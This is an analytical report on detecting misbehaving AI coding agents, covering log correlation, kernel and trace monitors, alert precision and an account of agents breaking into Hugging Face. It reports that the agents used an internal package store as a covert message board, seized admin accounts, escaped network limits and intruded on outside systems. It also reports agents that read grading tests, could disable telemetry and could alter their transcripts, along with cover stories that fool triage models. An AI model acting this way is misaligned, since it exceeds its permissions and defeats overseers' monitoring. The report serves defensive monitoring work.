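An analyst who gets an alert about the last entry works upwards. The analyst uses the job identifier to find the run in the run history, then uses its commit hash to find the push. The push came from Marta's account through an address that the whole office shares. The firewall entry gives the internal address and port behind it, which match a connection that process 4391 made from Marta's machine at the same time. The parent of that process is the coding agent, and a harness event links the agent's process to session 5c1e, which also contains Marta's instruction. She asked for the update, but the library's install script made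 the connection that triggered the alert without anyone requesting it.

| Join | Key | Usual cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Session to process | Session identifier, recorded with the process identifier | The harness exports nothing |
| Process to child process | Process identifier | The system reuses the number, or a container has its own numbering |
| Process to firewall entry | Address, port and time | Several containers share the address |
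| Firewall entry to push | Public address, account and time | The clocks disagree |
| Push to build job | Commit hash | The pipeline tests a commit with a different hash |
| Build job to host | Job identifier | The runner's records don't include it |

A clock error can cause an analyst to match a push to the wrong session. Suppose Marta had a second agent session open, which pushed a different change at 14:10:12. If the source-control service's clock is 30 seconds fast, it logs the first session's push, the library update, at 14:10:12. An analyst who matches pushes by account, address and time would then attribute the update to the second session.

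Shared addresses cause a similar problem on runners. If the company runs its build jobs in containers on one server, the firewall log may show only that the server contacted files.pdfmaker.example at 14:11:17. If five jobs were running at the time, any of them could have made the connection, and identifying which one did requires a connection record that includes the job identifier.

If an identifier is missing, the analyst can link only some of the records. Without harness events, for example, the analyst could establish that a coding agent on Marta's machine pushed the commit, but not what she had asked it to do. Commit hashes can also change. Some pipelines test a temporary merge of the pull request with the main branch, which has its own hash, and "Rebase and Merge" changes the hashes too. In these cases, the pull-request number is a better key. Old records may also have been deleted.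 If the company keeps firewall logs for 30 days and source-control logs for 180, it can trace a push to a machine for only 30 days after the push.

A company can make these records easier to link by setting up its logging in advance. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can export a commit's hash in the same event as the session identifier if the company turns on detailed tool logging. An analyst can then match a push to its session without comparing addresses or times. The company can also start the agent through a short script that adds the process identifier to every event as a custom attribute. Even then, the analyst has to check the time, because clearing the conversation in Claude Code starts a new session in the same process, and resuming an old session continues it in a new process.

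Shortening the chain of joins between records is worthwhile because errors accumulate. If each of five joins finds the right record 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time. When a join leaves several candidate records, the analyst should report all of them instead of choosing the most likely one.

### Linking a model's answer to system calls

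Joining logs after the fact works only if someone has recorded the keys. The monitor in *AgentSight* creates the links while the agent is running. It uses eBPF programs in the Linux kernel and works in four steps:

1. It attaches probes to the encryption library that the agent uses. The probes copy each request before encryption and each answer after decryption, so the monitor obtains the full text without a proxy.
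2. It records the system calls that start programs, open files and make connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.
3. It links each answer from the model to the system calls that followed, using three clues. The process must descend from the agent, the call should come within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the answer, and file names, addresses or commands in the answer should match the arguments of the call.
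4. It passes the linked record to a second language model, which judges whether anything in the session looks wrong and explains why.

In Marta's bug-fix session, the model might answer with the command "pytest tests/export". If a descendant of the agent starts pytest with that argument 140 milliseconds later, all three clues link the process to that answer. But if two subagents in one harness start the same tests within half a second of each other, the clues aren't enough to determine which subagent started which run.

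The researchers timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with the monitor and three times without it. The monitor added 0.4% to the time for compiling a project, 3.4% for exploring a repository and 4.9% for writing code.

In a staged attack, the agent had to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. The monitor recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified an attack with high confidence. A person could read 37 events in a few minutes, but when six agents worked together on one repository, 3,153 events remained after merging. The paper doesn't report how many of the links were correct, or how often the second model flags a harmless session.

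### Delayed actions and labelled files

AgentSight's method fails when an agent leaves code for another program to run later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using cron, the Linux service that starts programs at set times. A compromised agent writes a script that gives an attacker remote control of the machine, and adds it to cron's hourly schedule. The agent may have exited long before cron starts the script. The new process descends from cron, not from the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards its events. Even without the filter, the half-second time window would rule out a link, because cron runs the script only once an hour.

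AgentLoupe avoids this by attaching labels to files and network connections. It captures the text of model requests with eBPF and gives each new prompt a number. The agent's process carries the number, and any process it starts inherits it. When a labelled process writes a file, the monitor stores the number with the file, and any program that later opens or runs the file inherits the number. Sockets, the endpoints of network connections, pass on labels in a similar way. So when cron runs the attacker's script, the script's process has the number of the prompt that led to it. Older monitors can also follow a file from one process to the next, but they can trace it back only to the agent's process, which may have handled dozens of prompts.

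Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two cases. In the cron attack, it linked the remote-control connection to the original request. In the other case, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, and a later session read the file and ran the command in it. AgentLoupe gave the later prompt its own number and a pointer to the earlier one, so an analyst could tell the sessions apart and still see the link between them.

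The labels made AgentLoupe slow down two of three tasks more than AgentSight did. Over five runs of each task, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time for exploring a repository, 7.7% for compiling and 8.0% for writing code. AgentSight added 4.5%, 1.7% and 2.5% on the same machine. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes another eBPF monitor that tracks processes and files. In a controlled test, the monitor rebuilt a chain between processes that was missing from the application's own trace, and it added 0.2% to 3.5% to running times.

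Nobody has measured how often AgentLoupe's links are wrong. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that labels may spread too far or fail to spread where they should. For example, if Marta's agent edits the settings file that her shell reads at startup, every terminal she opens afterwards could pick up the label, and her own commands would appear to come from the agent. Labels also stay on one machine, so a build job that runs the agent's commit on a runner has no label. Bao and colleagues infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss both of their cases, but leave a direct comparison for later work.

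### AgentSpy and established monitoring tools

Security teams can collect much of the same evidence with tools that many already use. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) used auditd, the Linux service that records system calls, together with Zeek, which logs network traffic, and Falco, which checks system calls against rules. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, so every command, file and host in the records could be attributed to the agent or a program it had started, and there was no need to separate the agent's acts from its user's.

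In the first experiment, researchers gave Codex 77 tasks and ran each one three times with each of three models. They kept the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed their tests. Two of the researchers then read a summary of the commands, files and hosts in each combination and looked for activity unrelated to the task. They found some in 16 of the 88 (18%) and disagreed on very few cases.

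The rate varied widely between models. The researchers flagged 2 of 40 combinations with gpt-5.6-terra, 3 of 21 with glm-5.3-flash and 11 of 27 with deepseek-v4-flash. They flagged a combination if any of its three runs included an unrelated activity, even a mild one. In a task about finding fabricated citations, for instance, they counted the agent's DuckDuckGo searches for titles as unrequested network access. More seriously, agents using deepseek-v4-flash read the files with the grading tests in six tasks. The tests couldn't reveal this because they checked only the results. The overall rate of 18% shows that a passing result can hide unexpected activity, but it doesn't estimate how often agents do something harmful.

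The second experiment tested attacks through skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. The researchers chose one attack from each of five categories and ran it five times with a fourth model. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs, and Falco's rules detected 14 of these. They detected every completed attack that involved data theft, data destruction, denial of service or malware installation. The rules raised no alerts in the 32 runs without a completed attack, but 32 runs are too few to estimate a false-alert rate.

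The four missed attacks were all backdoors. The malicious script added a second remote (an address Git can push to) to the project's settings. No rule applied, because the settings file was in the folder where the agent was allowed to write and the agent never pushed to the new address. Bühler and colleagues point out that a custom rule could flag any new remote in a task that doesn't need one. A rule about unlisted hosts would catch a later push only if the attacker's repository were on an unfamiliar service.

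AgentSpy had no measurable effect on speed, but that isn't strong evidence that its overhead is small, because running times for the same task varied widely even when the set-up didn't change. The standard deviation over ten runs was between 7% and 85% of the median. Bühler and colleagues calculate that it would take 30 to 18,200 runs per condition to confirm differences as small as those they observed. The percentages for AgentSight and AgentLoupe come from three and five runs, so a difference of a few points between these monitors may be due to chance.

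### What agents' own traces add

System calls show what happened on a machine but not the instruction behind it. Many agents can export the instruction themselves in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry. An OpenTelemetry trace is made up of spans, each describing one piece of work with a start, an end and a list of attributes. A span can contain other spans, so the span for Marta's prompt would contain one for every model request and tool call that followed.

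OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for these attributes, including identifiers for the agent and the conversation, which are both useful for joining records. Claude Code also gives each prompt an identifier, so an analyst can retrieve everything that followed from one instruction. It can pass the trace's identifier to the commands it runs, so a test script that supports this can add its own spans to the trace. This gives an exact link where AgentSight would have to rely on timing.

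Traces can also show who approved an action. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) examined the data that five coding agents exported while running the same task. Four of the five recorded approval decisions, and Gemini CLI distinguished a person's approval from an automatic one. Operating-system records do not show this, because a command runs the same way whoever approved it. OpenTelemetry has no standard attribute for approvals, so each agent uses its own.

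The lack of a stable vocabulary is a wider problem. OpenTelemetry still labels its agent conventions "Development", so names can change. In Kovrr's test, the share of span attributes with standard names ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on the agent. An alert rule written for one agent's attribute names may match nothing in another agent's data, and the team will get no warning that the rule isn't working.

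The user's name may be missing too. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code connects with a plain API key or through another company's cloud, its events identify only the installation and the session. AWS's *Coding Agent Insights*, the documentation for a set of dashboards, tells customers to add the user, team and department themselves. Without this step, a trace could contain Marta's exact instruction but not her name.

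### The dispute over new telemetry

Practitioners disagree about whether monitoring agents requires new telemetry. Brockway (2026), in *Inheriting the Receipts*, argues that AI "does not require a new security paradigm". He says companies can extend their existing controls for identity, data loss, software development, monitoring and incident response to cover agents, and that the only new factor is speed. However, he also recommends logging every prompt, response and tool call where policy permits, and recording with each tool call who delegated it. Most companies' existing records don't contain this information, so his argument supports keeping existing teams and methods more than it supports relying on existing data.

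In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report finding at Datadog that application logs may capture an agent's final request to a service without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it. They conclude that a team needs traces of the whole session.

A record of prompts and answers isn't enough either. Datadog researchers reproduced an attack in which a malicious skill for Claude Code read the user's GitHub token and sent it to an attacker. The commands ran while the harness was still preparing the prompt. The model later refused to follow the skill, so a log of the conversation would have ended with a refusal even though the attacker already had the token. Records of program starts and network connections could reveal such a theft without relying on the model.

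AgentSpy used system calls alone to capture the commands that agents ran, so Kovrr's claim that the tool call exists "in exactly one place", the agent's telemetry, is too strong. Kovrr itself concedes that endpoint software with detailed command-line records narrows the gap in other records. The claim is more convincing for tool calls that start no program, such as a request through a connector, because operating-system records may show only an encrypted connection.

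Most of those making these arguments have a commercial interest in them. Datadog sells the tracing product that Levine and colleagues describe, Kovrr sells software that joins agent traces with other records, and AWS charges for storing telemetry. Brockway writes for TrustedSec, a consultancy that advises companies on the controls he wants to extend. Their technical points may still be right, but they support few of their claims with measurements.

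Researchers without a monitoring product to sell also favour new records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes checking each action before the agent carries it out. The check adds less than 10 milliseconds and produces a tamper-evident record, in which later changes can be detected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the logging of inputs, tool calls and results to agent developers, and the protection of those logs to the organisations that use the agents.

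A company eventually needs both kinds of record because they contain different information. It makes sense to begin with records of program starts and connections from developers' machines, because these also cover agents that nobody has declared. The company can then turn on traces for the agents it has approved, to capture their instructions and approvals.

### Gaps in an agent's account of itself

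Settings can leave a trace incomplete. Claude Code exports nothing to a company's collector by default. When an administrator turns export on, the events contain the length of each prompt but not its text, and recording tool arguments requires another setting. Anthropic says a further setting adds the output of some tools to traces, but only for calls that succeed. Documentation isn't always reliable on such points. When Kovrr tested a claim that GitHub's Copilot CLI would not export data over an unencrypted connection, the tool sent 407 KB, including prompts.

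Even a complete list of tool calls leaves out what happens inside each call. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a malicious script called sync_cache.sh. The trajectory contains one command, which ran the script and ended without an error. The audit log also shows that the script started curl, a program for transferring data, and that curl opened the user's private key and connected to drop.example.net. The difference is just as large in harmless sessions. In one run, a single piece of code in the trajectory produced 35 connections to a citation database.

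A tool call also doesn't show whether the action had any effect. If an agent sends a command to delete a file from cloud storage, its trace shows the command and the reply the agent received, but confirming that the file is gone requires the storage service's audit log. Kovrr therefore describes agent telemetry as a record of intent and recommends comparing it with records of effects. A mismatch between the two is a reason to investigate.

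The most serious weakness is that the agent may be able to change the record of its own session. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that the program under audit writes the transcript to files that its own tools can modify. In the paper's tests, three command-line agents resumed sessions after a forged record was added to their transcripts, and all three loaded it as a message from the user. Exported telemetry has a similar weakness, because Anthropic says that a settings file in a project can switch off the export of events or traces unless the company using the agent, or whoever starts the program, has fixed the setting elsewhere. An agent that can edit the project could therefore stop the export of data from later sessions, deliberately or by accident.

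Cryptography can't recover events that an agent never recorded. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so any later change to an entry breaks the chain. But if the harness omits or invents an event when it writes the log, the chain is still valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and inventions. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

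The same paper distinguishes proving that an agent broke a rule from proving that it didn't. One authentic record of a forbidden act can be enough to prove a violation, but to prove there was none, a team needs independent records that would have captured any such act. For example, Marta's company couldn't use her agent's trace alone to show that the agent never contacted an unlisted host, but a complete proxy log would be enough if all of the agent's traffic has to pass through the proxy.

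### Storing records beyond the agent's reach

An agent that runs under Marta's login can delete any file she can delete, including its own transcript and her shell history. With administrator rights, it could also stop the audit service and erase the local audit log. It might do this without intending to hide anything, for example while freeing disk space. The company should therefore send each entry to another machine as soon as it appears, using an account that can add entries but not read, change or delete them.

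Firewall and source-control logs are already on other machines, but that alone doesn't protect them. If Marta can delete pipeline runs, an agent with her login can too, so the company should export those records as well. The credential for sending logs also needs protection, because an agent that obtained it could add false entries, though it couldn't erase old ones. Anthropic warns customers not to put this credential in the settings of a shared cloud environment, where everyone who uses the environment can read it.

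Independent records also help detect missing telemetry. As Kovrr points out, an agent with its telemetry switched off looks like an agent that nobody is using. The company can tell them apart by comparing program starts with harness events. If a coding agent starts on Marta's machine at 14:02:08, sends requests to its model provider and has exported no event by 14:15, something has stopped the export. The cause is often a harmless fault, such as a failure in the script that supplies the credential for the log collector, but the company still has no record of the instruction for that session.

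## Deciding what raises an alert

Nobody can read the records of 1,000 agent sessions a day, so a security team needs rules to pick out the few sessions a person should review. A rule can prohibit an act, compare a session with earlier ones, or use a language model's judgement. Most teams will need a mixture, because companies change their agents, models and tasks every few weeks, and each kind of rule works poorly after a different kind of change.

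### Prohibitions, baselines and model judgements

| Kind of rule | Example | Catches | Misses | After a new agent, model or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibition | Alert if an agent opens a private SSH key | Acts that someone foresaw | Acts that nobody wrote a rule for | Old rules match new harmless habits, or stop matching because a program's name has changed |
| Departure from past behaviour | Alert if a build job contacts a new host | Unforeseen acts that look unusual | Harm that looks like ordinary work | Much harmless activity looks unusual until the rule has learned again |
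| Language model's judgement | Ask a model whether a session's acts fit its instruction | Acts that are wrong only in context | Acts with a plausible explanation | Verdicts can change although nobody has edited the rule |

Fixed prohibitions are the easiest to check, because one record is enough to raise an alert and the analyst can see which rule it matched. But security vendors wrote many of them with human attackers in mind, and harmless agents now trigger them. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes a week of June data from Windows machines. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of blocks that involved AI agents, counted by machine. One common trigger was a browser-automation add-on that decrypted the browser's stored credentials, almost certainly for a harmless purpose. Codex also tried to download Python from its official site with a Windows tool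 that attackers often use. When the security software blocked it, Codex tried variations for about ten minutes and then switched to a second such tool, a change of method that used to be a good sign of a human attacker.

Exempting the agent's program name from an alert rule would also exempt an attacker who hijacks the agent. Exempting only one known script in one folder is safer, but someone has to update that exception more often. Sophos recommends leaving some rules unchanged, such as those that detect the decryption of browser credentials, because that is risky whoever does it.

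Rules based on agents' past behaviour have to allow for how much that behaviour varies. Bühler and colleagues compared the commands, files and hosts in three runs of the same task and scored their similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical proportions). With one model, runs of the same task averaged 0.60, while sets that included runs of a different task averaged 0.30. Past behaviour can therefore help to tell one kind of task from another, but a rule strict enough to flag a small departure would also flag ordinary variation.

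A new model or harness version makes this worse by changing many sessions on the same day. If the team restarts the learning period, the rule raises no alerts for a while and may include harmful activity in its baseline of normal behavior. Keeping a separate baseline for each version and giving an update to a few users first both help.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) compared several kinds of rule on the same data. He simulated a technology company with 200 employees and 26 types of attack, including compromised laptops, dishonest insiders and misused services. The simulation did not include AI agents. Fixed rules found 73% of the attacks and raised 4,640 false alerts a day. Rules based on past behaviour found 56%, with 317 false alerts a day. A third set, which added context such as device inventories and exceptions for known harmless activity, found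 60%, with 62 false alerts a day. But the share of attacks that this third set found dropped from 85% to 22% on attack types that Canale wrote after tuning it. The simulation logged every system, so a real company would probably do worse.

### Precision and the base rate

Most sessions are harmless, so almost all the alerts from even a fairly accurate rule can be false. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a rule catches 90% of harmful sessions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. At 1,000 sessions a day, the rule produces on average 0.09 true alerts a day, or one every eleven days, and about ten false alerts a day. Its precision, the share of its alerts that concern a real problem, is 0.09 / (0.09 + 10), or about 0.9%, so an analyst would investigate about 110 false alerts for every true one.

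In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that are harmful (the base rate), *d* the share of those that the rule catches and *f* the false-alert rate:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Precision is one half when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so *f* = *bd* / (1 − *b*). In the example this is 0.0001 × 0.9 / 0.9999, or about 0.009%, which allows one false alert in 11,000 harmless sessions. Catching all the harmful sessions instead of 90% would raise the original rule's precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

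In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson applied this reasoning to detecting computer break-ins. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considers a small site with a million audit records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector flagged all 20, it would need a false-alert rate of 0.001% for two thirds of its alerts to be real. At a false-alert rate of 0.1%, only 2% of its alerts would be real.

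Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alerts security staff tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would have stopped trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false. A precision of one half is therefore a modest target.

The rule's precision depends on what the company counts as harmful. If that includes every unrequested web search, the base rate may be far higher than one in 10,000. At one in 100, the same rule would have a precision of 48%. It makes sense to put such minor problems in a daily summary and interrupt people only for serious ones, which need much stricter rules.

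### The limit on what 50 runs can show

Bühler and colleagues report that AgentSpy, which checks agents' system calls against fixed rules, produced "no false positives across 50 runs". If all 50 runs were harmless, a rule that wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing this result, since (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The test therefore can't rule out a false-alert rate of 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. In the example company, that rate would mean about 58 false alerts a day.

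But the agent carried out a planted attack in 18 of the 50 runs, so only the other 32 could have produced a false alert. That raises the upper limit to 8.9%, or 89 false alerts a day. The 32 runs also repeated five tasks, so they provide less evidence than 32 different tasks would. We can't tell from this test whether AgentSpy's rules are excellent or would overwhelm an analyst.

After a test with no false alerts, the upper limit on the false-alert rate is roughly three divided by the number of harmless sessions. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% therefore takes about 33,000 harmless sessions without a false alert. The example company has that many in just over a month. It can run a new rule silently for that long and have someone check each session the rule would have flagged. Nearly all of those sessions will be harmless, so a count in the dozens is enough to show that the rule misses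 the target, even before anyone has checked them. The count is out of date once the company changes the rule, the model or the harness.

### Requiring two signals

A team can reduce false alerts by alerting only when two rules match the same session. Suppose one rule flags unlisted hosts and another flags programs that the agent hasn't run before. Each flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both match in 81% of harmful sessions and 0.01% of harmless ones. The company would get one false alert every ten days and one true alert every twelve days, a precision of 45%.

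The errors are unlikely to be independent, because one harmless event can trigger both rules. When Marta's agent updated the PDF library, the installer ran an unfamiliar script, which contacted an unfamiliar host. Suppose 30% of the harmless sessions that match the first rule also match the second. The combined false-alert rate is then 1% × 30% = 0.3%, thirty times what it would be if the errors were independent. The company gets three false alerts a day, and precision falls to 2.6%. Before relying on a pair of rules, a team should count how many past false alerts from one also matched the other. Rules with different harmless causes make better pairs. For example, one rule could flag contact with an unlisted host and the other could flag the opening of a private key.

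Canale combines evidence into a risk score between 0 and 1 instead of requiring exactly two matches. Each signal has a weight *w* and changes the score from *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*), so two signals with a weight of 0.5 raise it from 0 to 0.75. Signals lose weight if their rule matches often. A signal with an initial weight of 0.8 drops to 0.4 if its rule matches ten times a day, and to 0.07 if it matches a hundred times. This discount led to 30 false alerts a day, compared with 290 under a milder one, and both found 62% of attacks. But the formula treats signals as independent, so a library update that triggers two rare rules still gets a high score.

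Scores work better when a team has linked its records. Canale let evidence about one account, device or service raise the scores of others connected to it. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, this increased the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in more than one layer of the company's systems. It made little difference for other attacks.

### Tests of language models that sort alerts

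Language models can sort the alerts that other rules raise and close those that look harmless. In Canale's simulation, a model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave GPT-4.1 access to a SIEM and had it investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. They tried five common ways of organising the investigation, then designed their own, AIDA, in which one model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 50 real and 50 false alerts.

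Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related check that runs before an agent acts. A fast model flags suspicious actions, and a slower second step re-examines only those. The second step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%.

| Test | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged | Model cost |
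|---|---|---|---|
| Canale, model sorting alone | 31–44% of attacks already detected | About 3 a day, down from 33 | $0.0008–0.009 per alert |
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common designs | 40–70% of alerts | 0.1–7% of alerts | $0.016–0.107 per alert |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | 3% of alerts | 1% of alerts | $0.109 per alert |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 | 2 of 50 alerts | 0 of 50 alerts | Not reported |
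| Anthropic, both steps | 17% of 52 actions | 0.4% of 10,000 actions | Not reported |

Cost is rarely an obstacle. Even with AIDA, sorting ten alerts a day would cost about a dollar. Errors matter more, but the error rates in the table aren't comparable. Anthropic's are per action, so if the check examines 100 of an agent's actions in a session, a rate of 0.4% gives a 33% chance of at least one false block, assuming independent errors. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 50 harmless alerts, but the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is still nearly 6%, the same as for the hypothetical 50 harmless runs.

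The test of AIDA was unusually easy for a fixed rule. Two of the SIEM's rules, both about failed web requests, had raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Passing on all alerts from those two rules and no others would have beaten AIDA, which caught 218 attack alerts and passed on 12 harmless ones. Nobody would have known in advance that this would work, but the test doesn't show that AIDA can handle attacks that resemble normal work.

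Tsegai and colleagues found that models often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing had happened. With one common design, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when at least one search found some. Asking a model to review its own verdict made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

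Several designs run together can still all miss the same attack. All five common designs missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts. The designs used the same underlying model, which probably contributed to the overlap.

Replacing the model can also change the results greatly. On a subset of 300 alerts, AIDA's F1 score ranged from 0.10 to 0.95 across five openly available models, and the best was one of the two smallest. A company therefore needs to repeat its tests when its vendor updates the model.

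A false explanation in the records may also mislead a model. Canale simulated an attacker who could write text such as a command line or a stated justification, see the verdict and try again. Cover stories, such as a claim that a colleague had authorised the program for an urgent fix, worked better than instructions such as "classify as benign", which rarely worked. Within eight attempts, the attacker got a small model to close 56% of the attacks it had previously kept open, and a stronger model to close 17%. An agent's own explanations could mislead a model in the same way, so Anthropic removes them and shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Most existing records lack the user's messages, so a model that sorts these records has less information.

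Limiting which alerts a model may close is safer. Canale's final design sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only if it stated at least 90% confidence. This reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without missing an attack in the first three simulated periods, though the model missed four attacks in the next three periods. The confidence requirement is weak protection because some models Canale trained for the job stated 90% confidence every time.

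OpenAI's experience suggests that a very low alert rate is possible. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a model-based monitor checked tens of millions of sessions by OpenAI's internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none raised the most severe kind. This is at most about one alert in 10,000 sessions, close to the rate needed for a precision of one half in the earlier example. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything that employees reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, so this doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

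### Testing with planted events

A company can measure how much its monitoring misses by planting harmless events that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused each action an agent proposed. One request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did no harm. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

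Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have helped very little. Testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands, so the classifier and testers together would have stopped 89.6%. Anthropic used the study to justify making the classifier the default, and testers may have been less careful with a test project than they would be with their own code. Still, analysts who close false alerts all day may well become careless in the same way.

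Marta's company could leave a fake private key on a test machine and have an agent upload it to a server that the company owns but hasn't put on the allow list. The key opens nothing, but the upload leaves the same kinds of records as a real theft. The company could also have an agent approve its own change in a test repository, or have a build job contact an unused host. Analysts shouldn't know when a test is coming, but someone who can call off the response should, so that nobody halts a release because of it.

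The people who write the rules shouldn't choose all the events in the test, or it will cover only what they already thought of. Canale's final design found 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types. Apollo Research, a safety company, included attacks that Anthropic had never seen when it retested Anthropic's improved classifier.

For each event, the team should record which stages it passed and when. Invented results for 20 events might look like this:

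| Stage | Events that reached it | Median time since the act |
|---|---|---|
| The record arrives in the SIEM | 19 | 1 minute |
| A rule raises an alert | 17 | 3 minutes |
| The sorting model leaves the alert open | 14 | 4 minutes |
| An analyst opens the alert | 13 | 40 minutes |
| Someone contacts the owner or stops the session | 12 | 65 minutes |

Analysts saw 65% of the events, and someone responded to 60%. The largest loss came from the sorting model, which closed three of the 17 alerts, so the team should first restrict what the model can close. But with only 20 events, the 95% range for the response rate runs from 36% to 81%, so 14 responses in the next test wouldn't prove that anything had improved.

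The team should repeat the test whenever the model, harness or rules change, and should run some tests at night and on weekends. If it plants one event a week, analysts in the earlier example will see more planted events than real ones. The analysts should treat each alert as real until the organiser confirms that it was a test.

The median response time leaves out the eight events that nobody responded to. A better measure is the share of all 20 events that got a response within a fixed time, based on how quickly an agent can do harm. In the first example, a colleague merged the agent's change 39 minutes after Marta started the session, so a response after 65 minutes would have come too late to prevent the merge.

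## What the records showed in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into production systems at Hugging Face, the site for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Hugging Face's staff found the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access. They could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally, but they also used it to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes what it recorded and how its staff responded.

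### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

| Date | What the records showed | Who saw it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Notes between agents, and internet access that the rules didn't allow | An internal team | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | A port sweep inside the research environment | Incident responders | The evaluation didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | An outage of Artifactory, then signs that someone had taken it over | Incident responders | Rebuild Artifactory and resume cyber evaluations on 7 July |
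| 8 to 13 July | New notes, internet access and the Hugging Face compromise | OpenAI reports no alert | None |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests by Artifactory's accounts | Incident responders | Stop the ExploitGym runs |

A port sweep is an attempt to find out which services on a network accept connections. The responders who investigated the June alert traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that its agents, which were supposed to work alone, were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but scanning a network is a normal step in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like expected behavior.

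The responders apparently missed a more serious compromise from the evening before the alert, when agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. OpenAI reports finding an unauthorised account only on 5 July, nine days later, after the agents' heavy use had made Artifactory unavailable. An alert on every new administrator account could have exposed the takeover on the first evening, and writing it would have required no knowledge of agents.

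The response to the outage was much more thorough. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had used. But at 12:56 UTC on 6 July, nearly twelve hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, there were three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through it. Cyber evaluations resumed the next day, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route.

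OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems and 22 days after the alert on 27 June. The agents hadn't yet attacked Hugging Face's servers at the time of the alert, so OpenAI missed an opportunity to act before the intrusion. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the intrusion, because later runs used different weaknesses. It would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to investigate the message board before starting more evaluations.

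### Failures to record, interpret, pass on and act

Nearly all of the agents' activity was recorded. OpenAI later dated the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to 20 April, five weeks before the internal team noticed anything. In July, agents wrote their notes as folder names, so the package store contained the text. The main gap was that many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so an entry under it didn't identify the agent responsible. OpenAI's coverage of other systems was probably uneven too, since it plans a common baseline for monitoring identities, networks and control systems across research environments, and more sensors on individual machines.

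Interpretation was a bigger problem. OpenAI had the models' written reasoning, but it had mainly monitored the reasoning of internal coding agents, not research workloads. Nobody was systematically checking these sessions for the behaviour that later reviews found. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. However, OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident and doesn't report how many harmless sessions the monitor would have flagged. Detecting a known incident in old data is much easier than detecting a new one, as Canale found when he tried his detection rules on new types of attack.

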